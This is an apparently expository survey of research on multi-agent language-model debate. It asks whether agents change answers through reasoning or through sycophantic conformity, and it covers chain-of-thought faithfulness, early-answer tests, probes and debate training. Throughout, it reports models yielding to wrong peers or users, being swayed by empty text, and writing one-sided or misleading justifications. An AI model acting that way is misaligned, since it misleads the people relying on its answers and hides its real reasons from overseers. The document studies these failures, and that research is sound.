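When one peer changed to the right answer, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. A few agents may therefore have recognised the answer on sight, as some people in the lily pad experiment apparently did. Most switched to it only when more peers gave it, although one correct peer should have been enough if they had recognised it. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the agents had worked out their mistakes, but the agents could have reached the same answers by counting peers.

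An agent that changes its answer only after reading its peers' reasons may still not be responding to those reasons. Hao and colleagues gave agents a single peer who supported a wrong answer, and varied what the peer wrote. When the peer only asserted that the answer was correct, GPT-4o adopted it in 64.8% of cases. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added two paragraphs of empty prose, such as a claim that the option fitted the question's overall context, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the empty prose instead halved the rate, from 23.8% to 11.8%, while the false argument raised it to 37.2%.

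These figures are much too high to describe ordinary debates, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In 193 of the 500 cases, the wrong answer was also the agent's original answer, although the prompt stated otherwise. The comparison between the kinds of text is more useful. It suggests that an argument's content affects all the models tested, but that GPT-4o can also respond to text that only looks like an argument.

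A move to a wrong answer is just as ambiguous. The agent may have changed its answer without peer influence, as in the 452 cases in the control. It may have followed a majority that was more likely than not to be right but happened to be wrong, or it may have checked a false argument and missed the flaw. Only an agent that gives up its answer for the sake of agreement is sycophantic in the sense used here, and the recorded answers don't distinguish this case from the others.

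If sycophancy caused the harmful changes and reasoning caused the helpful ones, a warning against conformity should reduce only the harmful ones. Hao and colleagues tested such a warning on the 20% of pairs in which their statistical model predicted peer adoption was most likely. The prompt told agents not to change "merely because other agents selected a different option", and to change only if they could identify a concrete reason. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, changes from wrong to right by 2.1, and changes between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy did not detectably improve. The first two effects are small and uncertain, but there is no sign that the warning reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones.

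## Language-model agents: whether the written reasoning explains the change

An agent in a debate usually writes some reasoning before it gives its new answer. Suppose it first answers B, reads two peers who argue for C, writes three paragraphs about the question and ends with C. The paragraphs may have led it to C, or the peers' messages may already have moved it to C and the paragraphs only defend an answer it would have given anyway. The transcript looks the same in both cases. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the 487 agents that switched only after seeing their peers' reasoning seem to have responded to what they read, but this doesn't show whether their own writing made any difference.

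Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. The worry that language models' explanations are unfaithful goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how they added text to a prompt to favour a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards it, but their written reasoning didn't mention the added text.

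Omitting an influence from an explanation is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it. But when they drew 16 explanations per question from one of the models, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They argue that many such explanations are incomplete rather than false. Similarly, a debating agent may write only about the question even when its peers influenced it. A researcher has to alter the written reasoning to find out whether it affected the agent's answer.

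### Stopping an agent before it writes

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Arnesh Batra and colleagues test whether an agent's written reasoning explains its change of answer by removing that reasoning. Three copies of a small model debated for three rounds after their first answers, with a no-peer control of the same length. For each response in which an agent changed its answer, the researchers deleted the reasoning, inserted the opening of the final-answer line, and checked which option letter the model rated most likely to come next. At that point the agent had read its peers' messages but written nothing about them. The researchers repeated the test with part or all of the reasoning left in.

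The table shows how often the forced answer matched the new answer that the agent gave in the full run.

| Model | Before any reasoning, debate | Before any reasoning, no peers | After all the reasoning, debate | After all the reasoning, no peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 94.1% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 86.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 97.0% | 98.1% |

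In about two thirds of Qwen's changes in debate, the new answer was already the model's first choice before it had written any reasoning for it, so that reasoning can't have put the answer ahead initially. In the other third, and in about half of the changes by Llama and Gemma, the new answer moved ahead only later, so the written reasoning may well have contributed.

Agents could have changed their answers on different kinds of question in the debate and in the control, so Batra and colleagues also compared the rates on questions where agents changed their answers in both runs. The differences were about the same: 40.9 points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma. Agents that kept their answer matched 97% to 99% of the time with or without peers, so the test isn't simply good at guessing final answers.

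The low rates without peers are not surprising, because the control prompt contains no new argument for another answer, so most changes have to begin while the agent is writing. The models also sampled words with some randomness, which can change the direction of the reasoning.

### Two controls, and what a match means

The forced answer comes sooner than the agent's usual one, so Batra and colleagues checked whether the missing text itself affected the result. They ran two further tests, on Qwen only. In one, they replaced the agent's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, made by repeating the sentence "Let me work through this carefully". In the other, they used reasoning the model had written about a different question.

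| What came before the forced answer | Match in debate | Match without peers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 |
| Neutral filler | 62.9% | 15.6% | 47.3 |
| Reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% | 4.6 |

The filler made little difference, so the gap doesn't depend on the amount of text between the peers' messages and the answer. The unrelated reasoning almost closed the gap, and the researchers take this to show that text that merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But the gap closed mainly because the rate without peers more than doubled, while the rate in debate fell by only 13 points.

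A likely explanation is that the unrelated reasoning distracted the model. Most questions in the benchmark seem to offer only two options, such as complying with a request or refusing it. A model that picked at random on these questions would match its later answer about half the time, and both rates are close to that. If the model was distracted, this control shows that irrelevant text can spoil the measurement, but it provides little evidence about peers.

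The same arithmetic makes "committed at read", the researchers' term for a match before any reasoning, too strong. The test records only which letter is most likely, so on a question with two options, an agent that gives the new answer 51% and the old one 49% counts as committed. Rates near half, like those of Llama and Gemma in debate, could therefore come largely from agents that were undecided when they started to write. The peers still had an effect, because agents without peers mostly favoured their old answer at that point. Reporting the probability of the new answer as well as its rank would show how many agents had settled on it.

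### What an early answer leaves open

Nora might understand Sam's point while he is still making it. If she later explains the answer in her own words, her explanation could be accurate even though it comes after the decision.

Agents are in a similar position, because their peers' messages contain worked arguments as well as answers. A model processes those arguments as it reads them, so it can respond to a good reason before it writes anything. An early answer therefore shows that the agent didn't need its own written reasoning to reach it, but doesn't establish compliance.

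Models also reach answers early when nobody is pressuring them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that, on 67% of test questions, a forecasting model forced to answer at once gave the same answer as it usually did after reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning.

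The three models that Batra and colleagues tested have only 8 to 10 billion parameters. Larger models might behave differently, and the difficulty of the question probably matters too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b answer before they had finished reasoning, with no peers involved. On questions that mostly tested recall, these early answers agreed well with the final ones almost from the start. On graduate-level science questions, agreement began near chance and rose as the reasoning went on. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 needed more of their reasoning to settle the recall questions. In a debate, a large model might settle even earlier than Qwen when it can recall the answer, and rely more on its written reasoning when it has to work the answer out.

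Reading a finished argument may also change how a model works. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen models worked through school mathematics problems. When researchers stopped the models after the first step, the models had the right answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right. But when the models read a completed solution, they tended to take its stated answer without retracing the steps. A debating agent receives completed solutions from its peers, so it could skip work it would have done alone. This would be closer to deference than to cognitive change, even if the answer is right.

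### Which part of the message moved the answer

Batra and colleagues used the same kind of forced answer to find out what agents respond to as they read. They measured how strongly an agent favoured a disagreeing peer's answer Y over its own earlier answer X:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each option. An increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7. The researchers compared the full peer messages with the answers alone, the reasoning without its final-answer line, and no peer messages.

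For Qwen, the answers alone raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The reasoning alone raised m by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7, and the full messages raised it by 1.95, multiplying the odds by 7. The reasoning thus accounts for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects. Its share is 60% in Gemma, and 66% in Llama on questions about values. The sum of the separate effects is smaller than the effect of the full message in Llama, and larger in Gemma.

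This is evidence against the idea that agents merely copy the answer at the end of a message. However, even without its last line, an argument for C usually makes clear which answer it supports. The reasoning is also much longer, and a model could respond to the extra length and confidence without checking any of the steps, as GPT-4o seemed to do when Hao and colleagues gave it empty prose. A fairer test would compare sound arguments with equally long and confident ones that contain a mistake in a crucial step.

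Other experiments kept the text the same and changed its supposed source. In one, a single peer was described as either a tenured professor in the field or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In another, the researchers swapped the labels on responses from debates, so that an agent saw a peer's text as its own previous opinion. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that the agent favoured the answer in that text.

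| Change in the stated source | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| The agent's own opinion instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A peer's stated record mattered more than their title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This looks like reasonable deference, but the argument was the same in each case, so the difference can't reflect a better understanding of it.

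An agent gives the same text more weight when the text is labeled as its own. The label itself caused this effect, since moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed almost nothing. The extra weight should make it harder for peers to change the agent's mind, which complicates the view that agents yield too easily.

### Three arguments for the same wrong answer

If agents respond to one another's messages before doing any reasoning of their own, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Batra and colleagues counted how often all three agents ended with the same wrong answer. The share rose from 6.6% of questions without peers to 9.8% in debate for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points for Gemma. Debate hardly changed the majority's accuracy compared with a vote on the first answers. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and the 0.5-point gain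 for Llama could be due to chance.

A rise in unanimous mistakes doesn't by itself show sycophancy, because debate makes unanimity more common whether the group is right or wrong. On questions where the agents first split two to one, they reached unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as without peers, usually on the initial majority's answer. Accuracy barely improved, so some of the additional agreement was bound to be on wrong answers.

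The researchers also estimated how many independent opinions a group contains. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures, three agents are worth

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This gives three if their mistakes are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that the agents had first disagreed about, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without peers. A person who reads the transcript at that point finds three written arguments for the answer, but they amount to little more than one opinion.

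In 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues found 253 in which the group started with a correct majority and lost it. Keeping the first vote in every debate would have prevented 251 of these losses but also 804 corrections, so stopping the discussion early isn't an obvious remedy.

### Reasoning can reduce sycophancy and hide it

An agent that settles on an answer while writing may still reason poorly. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, all since superseded, a suggested answer from a user or a supposed Stanford professor. The study included no peer agents. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The suggested answer always differed from the one the model had given without a suggestion, and on questions with a correct answer it was always wrong.

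The table covers questions that the model had first answered correctly, and shows how often it switched to the suggested answer.

| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
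| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning protected five of the six models, in some cases by a wide margin, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with it. So written reasoning can affect the final answer.

The written reasoning is less useful for finding out why a model gave in. When models followed the suggestion on factual questions, their explanations most often supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. Less often, the models made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, they typically listed only the advantages of the suggested view. Feng and colleagues call such justifications deceptive, but a model that has been persuaded can also give a one-sided argument. The reasoning was not much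 more informative when it helped a model resist a suggestion that it followed in its direct answer. In those cases, the text most often ignored the suggestion.

Comparing explanations written with and without a suggestion doesn't help much, because their length, vocabulary and sentence structure were nearly the same. As with children's explanations, a fluent reason is poor evidence unless a researcher can check it against something else.

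Feng and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of three of the models at ten points during their reasoning. Some began by favouring their original answer and moved towards the suggested one, while others moved the opposite way. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt. Part of this movement comes from how they grouped the cases. For example, one group contained only questions on which the model gave in when answering directly but not after reasoning, so some movement away from the suggestion was to be expected. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) provides separate support for the researchers' conclusion. It removed individual sentences from models' reasoning to find the ones that committed a model to the user's answer, and found that agreement developed gradually.

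The apparent conflict between these results and the early answers in debate may arise because peers supply an argument with their answer, while a user who says "I think the answer is C" leaves the model to construct one. Researchers could test this by giving the same model bare suggestions on some questions and full arguments on others, and forcing an answer at the same points in both conditions.

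### What internal activity can reveal

If the written reasoning is unreliable, researchers may learn more from the numbers a model computes before it produces each word. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a distinction in those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or false. If the probe works on new examples, the numbers contain information about that distinction, but the model may not use that information.

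A probe of Qwen's activity distinguished peers described as professors from those described as members of the public with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the peer's title barely changed the model's answers. Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. Batra and colleagues trained probes for emotional and moral concepts on shuffled labels, which should have made them useless. On Qwen's activity during debates, these probes still separated moral questions from knowledge questions with a median score of 0.685, because the topics themselves produce different activity. A probe should therefore have to outscore one trained on shuffled labels.

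To learn whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and test the effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) did this with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The study identified the heads that responded most differently to true and false statements, and those that responded most differently to correct and incorrect user opinions. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

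Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. The silencing experiment is good evidence that these heads help Gemma resist a mistaken user. It is weaker evidence about the 28% of cases in which the model agreed even with the heads active. Pandey found the heads by averaging over prompts, without separating those on which the model resisted from those on which it gave in, so the signal could be strong in the first group and weak in the second. Comparing its strength in the two groups would test the conclusion more directly.

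Researchers also disagree about how much the two tasks share. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found limited overlap between the internal pattern linked to sycophancy and patterns previously linked to truth. Pandey replies that the same heads can carry different signals in different tasks. The word "know" in his title overstates what his experiments show. He limits his claim to a signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and says it isn't about conscious knowledge or intent. He also tested single messages from users, not debates between agents.

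### Agents that yield to their peers

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internals of agents facing peers who all gave the same wrong answer. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, an agent has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid. The agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then said "Rome", and the agent answered again, with nobody having mentioned Spain or Italy.

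For agents that gave in, the researchers measured how often the original intermediate step ranked among the 100 words that the model's internal activity indicated most strongly, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place or institution. The difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some agents might have worked backwards to the step from their earlier answer, which was still in the prompt. But when the researchers hid that answer, the difference was between 0.25 and 0.43 in all four models.

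They then strengthened the signal for the original step in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely again in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated place. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.6-27B (19% compared with 9%) and did not appear in Gemma or Llama. So the Qwen models could still get from the old premise to the old answer, although they had just stated a different answer.

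A low reading doesn't show that an agent has changed its mind. When a coordinator told agents to give the peers' answer whatever they believed, almost all of them did, and the reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to nearly zero in the other models. These agents were complying by design, but the measurement would not have identified most of them as compliant.

A high reading also doesn't show that an agent privately disagrees. Ni and Zou stress that representing a premise isn't the same as believing it. The question is still about the Sagrada Familia, which is enough to bring Spain to mind. Similarly, Nora can be convinced that the amounts are the same and still notice that the juice stands higher. A useful follow-up would run the experiment on questions that the agent first gets wrong, with peers who correct it and explain why. If the old premise were just as easy to find in those agents,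 finding it would be poor evidence of private disagreement.

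## What a post-test could mean for a language model

When Nora takes a post-test, she brings whatever she has kept from her argument with Sam, but a language model normally retains nothing from a debate. The debate doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a text, so it affects the model only while the text of the debate is in the prompt. If a researcher asks the question again in a new conversation, the model is in the same state as before the debate, and the researcher has only repeated the pre-test.

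The answer may still differ from the first one. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions three times each, in separate calls with identical prompts, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. After a debate, an agent could therefore seem to return to its old answer, or to keep its new one, by chance. Some agents save notes between conversations, but the change is then in the notes, which the model reads like any other text.

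### Three substitutes

A researcher can instead keep only part of the debate's text in the model's context, keep all of it and change the problem, or train the model on the text.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept reasoning | Deletes the peers' messages, leaves the agent's own revised reasoning and asks the same question | The reasoning supports the answer without the peers | The agent repeats whatever appears as its own answer |
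| New problem | Leaves the debate in the conversation and gives a transfer item | The agent can use the idea elsewhere | The agent copies a method from its peers, or could already solve the problem |
| Training | Adjusts the weights using text from many debates, then tests the model alone | The debates contained something that lasts | Extra practice, or training on answers already known to be right |

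### The price of a coat

Suppose a shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. An agent answers that the coat costs £80 again, because the changes cancel out. Two peers answer £75, since the rise takes the price to £100 and a quarter of £100 is £25. The agent switches to £75. (Current models would get this right at once, so a real test needs harder problems.)

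For the kept-reasoning test, the researcher deletes the peers' messages and asks about the coat again. The result depends on what the agent wrote when it switched. If it wrote only "the other agents are right, so £75", only the answer remains, and repeating it is no more informative than Nora remembering "the same". If it wrote that the cut applies to £100, the reasoning doesn't depend on the peers, but the agent may still repeat £75 without checking. The researcher can test for this by planting a mistake, such as "a quarter of £100 is £20, so the coat costs £80". An agent that works through the steps should correct this to £75.

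*Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which describes a way to reduce blind conformity in debates, includes a prompt that would suit this test. The agent sees its own earlier reasoning without any peers' messages, and has to derive its least certain step again and correct it "only if a concrete error is found". That condition favours keeping the old answer, so agents from a no-peer control should get the same prompt. Models in *Who Convinced Whom?* gave the same text more weight when it appeared as their own, which also favours the old answer, so the researcher should also try presenting the reasoning as another agent's.

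Even with these precautions, the test is weak evidence of what the agent learned. Once the peers' messages are gone, the model receives the same prompt whether the agent wrote the reasoning after a debate or the researcher pasted it in.

For the new-problem test, the researcher leaves the debate in the agent's context and asks about a town of 2,000 people whose population falls by 10% and then rises by 10%. The answer is 1,980, because the rise applies to 1,800 people, so the agent can't get it right by repeating "£75". But the agent may have learned only to expect a lower number after a rise and a fall, so the researcher should add a case in which the two changes cancel out. If the £80 coat goes up by 25% and then down by 20%, it costs £80 again. An agent that expects a lower number will answer below £80, and one that adds the percentages will say £84.

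The genetics students who answered Smith and colleagues' second question had to remember what their neighbours had said, whereas the agent still has its peers' worked solution in the prompt and could follow it line by line with new numbers. It would help to test the agent on such problems in a fresh conversation and after reading one correct solution, as well as after debates. If it solved 40 of 100 problems in a fresh conversation but 70 in each of the other two conditions, the debates added nothing beyond what one correct solution provides. Hao and colleagues and *Who Convinced Whom?* scored agents only on the questions they had debated, so neither study can show whether debate has a further effect.

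### Asking agents in private

An early study more closely followed the pre-test and post-test design used with children. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss survey questions, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union, in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion.

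Agents that disagreed with the other four before a debate changed their private answer in 46% of cases, and 88% of those changes were to the group's final answer. Other agents voiced a different view during the discussion but returned to their original view in private. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this temporary change as conformity, much as a psychologist would if Nora gave Sam's answer in front of him and dropped it once he had left.

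However, the interviewer referred to "the previous discussion" when asking the final question, and the discussion was apparently still in the prompt. The agents no longer had an audience, but they could still use their peers' arguments, as if Nora had taken her post-test alone with a transcript of everything Sam had said.

The study also lacked a no-peer control. Agents changed their private answer 15% of the time even in groups that had agreed from the start. In groups with a lone dissenter, the dissenter changed answers 46% of the time and members of the majority 31%, so much of the dissenters' rate may have nothing to do with being outnumbered. Some agents that opened a discussion changed their answer before anyone else had spoken. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to perceived peer pressure, because the agents knew who the other participants were, but the new prompt alone might have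 caused the change.

Hao and colleagues added the missing control to this design. Qian used 50 questions from the same collection of surveys and recorded each agent's choice without showing it to the others. The last choice matched the first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Qian's newer models may be steadier, but the agents gave these choices while replying to a peer, not in a separate interview. Neither study tested whether an agent's changed answer survived after the peers' messages were deleted.

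### Reversing the pressure

A researcher can also try a counter-suggestion, in which new peers argue for £80 after the agent has moved to £75. If the agent moves back, it may just be following the latest messages. If it stays, it may understand the problem, or it may be sticking to its last answer.

Qian's measurements come close to this test. After a peer pushed back, the probability of the option an agent already held barely changed, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and falling by 1.3 for Inkling. Yet Qwen's agreement with its own earlier statement usually weakened after the same kind of pushback. An agent can keep its answer while its support for the reasons declines, which looks more like stubbornness than understanding.

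But few of these agents had changed their answers earlier, so the result doesn't show how firmly an agent defends an answer it has just adopted. The questions were also matters of opinion, so there is no way to say whether the agents should have moved. (Answers also settle in the twelve-round debates of *Who Convinced Whom?*, but by then most groups agree and nobody is left to object.)

A researcher would have to use both faulty and sound objections to distinguish understanding from stubbornness. An agent that understands percentages should keep its correct answer of £75 when a peer makes a faulty argument for £80. If earlier peers had instead persuaded it of a wrong answer, it should abandon that answer when it reads a sound correction. A stubborn agent would keep its answer in both cases, and an agent that follows the latest message would change its answer in both.

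The researcher can also write into the record an answer that the agent never gave, which is impossible with Nora. Half of the runs could show £75 as the agent's earlier answer and half £80. If the agent defends both equally firmly, its defence comes from seeing the answer as its own.

### Training on debates

Training can leave a lasting change in a model, which researchers can test for with no debate in the prompt. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which agents debate maths problems and a model then trains on the results. The model earns most of its reward for matching the answer the agents settled on, so the method needs no answer key. The researchers trained six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested each alone. On GSM-Plus, a set of difficult school maths problems, accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points. The trained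 models also beat a live debate among three untrained agents by 2.4 points.

The gains carried over to other tasks, but they shrank as the tasks became less similar. Models trained on the easier problems in GSM8K, a related set, gained an average of about 5.1 points on GSM-Plus, 2.5 on hard science questions, and 1.7 on both easy science and common-sense questions. The smallest model lost 1.6 points on easy science and 2.2 on common sense. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 5.8 points on "all other benchmarks", which is higher than any of these averages.

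It is less clear that the models gained from disagreement. Srivastava and colleagues also trained three models only on problems that had led to at least one round of critique. These models did 4.4 points worse on average than models trained on every problem, including those on which the agents had agreed at once. The full set was larger, so the extra practice may explain the difference, in which case practice may matter more than disagreement. The training also rewarded brevity and correct formatting, which could account for part of the gain.

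The gain could also come from the vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debate among small models beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on tasks with room for improvement. But debate never beat a vote over an equal number of answers from agents that hadn't communicated. A model trained on the results of such votes might therefore gain as much as one trained on debates.

Some studies of debate training never test the model alone, or report such a test only as a side result. *MADA-RL* (2026) computes accuracy from the last round of a debate. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of a model on 500 problems and has them debate again in the main test. Their accuracy on competition maths was 5.9 to 13.8 points higher than the untrained model's. The study also trains a single copy on debate answers and tests it without a debate. The table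 compares this copy's accuracy with the untrained model's.

| Model | Arithmetic, before and after | School maths, before and after | Competition maths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.0%, then 87.2% | 75.6%, then 75.0% | 46.8%, then 48.9% |
| Phi-3 4B | 88.3%, then 92.2% | 81.2%, then 83.6% | 45.6%, then 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.8%, then 17.7% | 35.6%, then 51.2% | 16.6%, then 17.2% |
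| LLaMA-3 8B | 43.2%, then 44.0% | 75.0%, then 81.6% | 46.8%, then 48.8% |

On competition maths the gains are only 0.6 to 4.6 points, and judging by the reported standard errors, any of them could be due to chance. Mistral's 15.6-point gain on school maths is much too large to be due to chance. Subramaniam and colleagues also report that agents trained on competition maths did well on school maths, but those agents were debating during the test, so the result doesn't show what one of them could do alone.

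A larger model's debates can also teach a smaller one. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) report average gains of 4% to 6% on the kind of task used for training and 1% to 3% on others. They kept only reasoning that led to answers known to be correct, so the smaller models benefited from an answer key as well as from the debates. In one comparison on school maths, learning from debates raised accuracy by 1.62 points, while learning from the smaller model's own solutions raised it by 0.99. The difference may come from the larger model's better solutions rather than the debating. A pilot study found that models trained on final answers alone generalised poorly, as one would expect of a child who had simply accepted Sam's answer.

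*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a better comparison group. Two versions of each model practised maths problems and earned rewards for right answers. One version also had to read two of its own earlier solutions, which reached different answers, and solve the problem again. Working alone on four sets of maths problems, this version averaged 32.3% against the other version's 30.8% at 3 billion parameters, 52.4% against 51.1% at 4 billion, and 56.3% against 52.7% at 8 billion. It also wrote four or eight more solutions per problem during training, so extra practice could explain some of the lead.

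Liu and colleagues also made a comparison that held the amount of practice constant. When they picked the two solutions at random, so that some pairs agreed, all three models scored 0.3 to 1.8 points lower than with pairs that always disagreed. This is some evidence that disagreement itself helps. However, the disagreeing pairs always included the model's most common answer, so they may have contained a correct solution more often. The tests covered only maths, so they can't show whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

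Even a well-controlled training study tests something different from Nora's post-test. Researchers choose which debates to use and which answers to reward, and the weights change in response to thousands of texts. If the trained model does better alone, those texts contained something useful, but the agents that changed their answers in the original debates may still have been deferring to or copying their peers.
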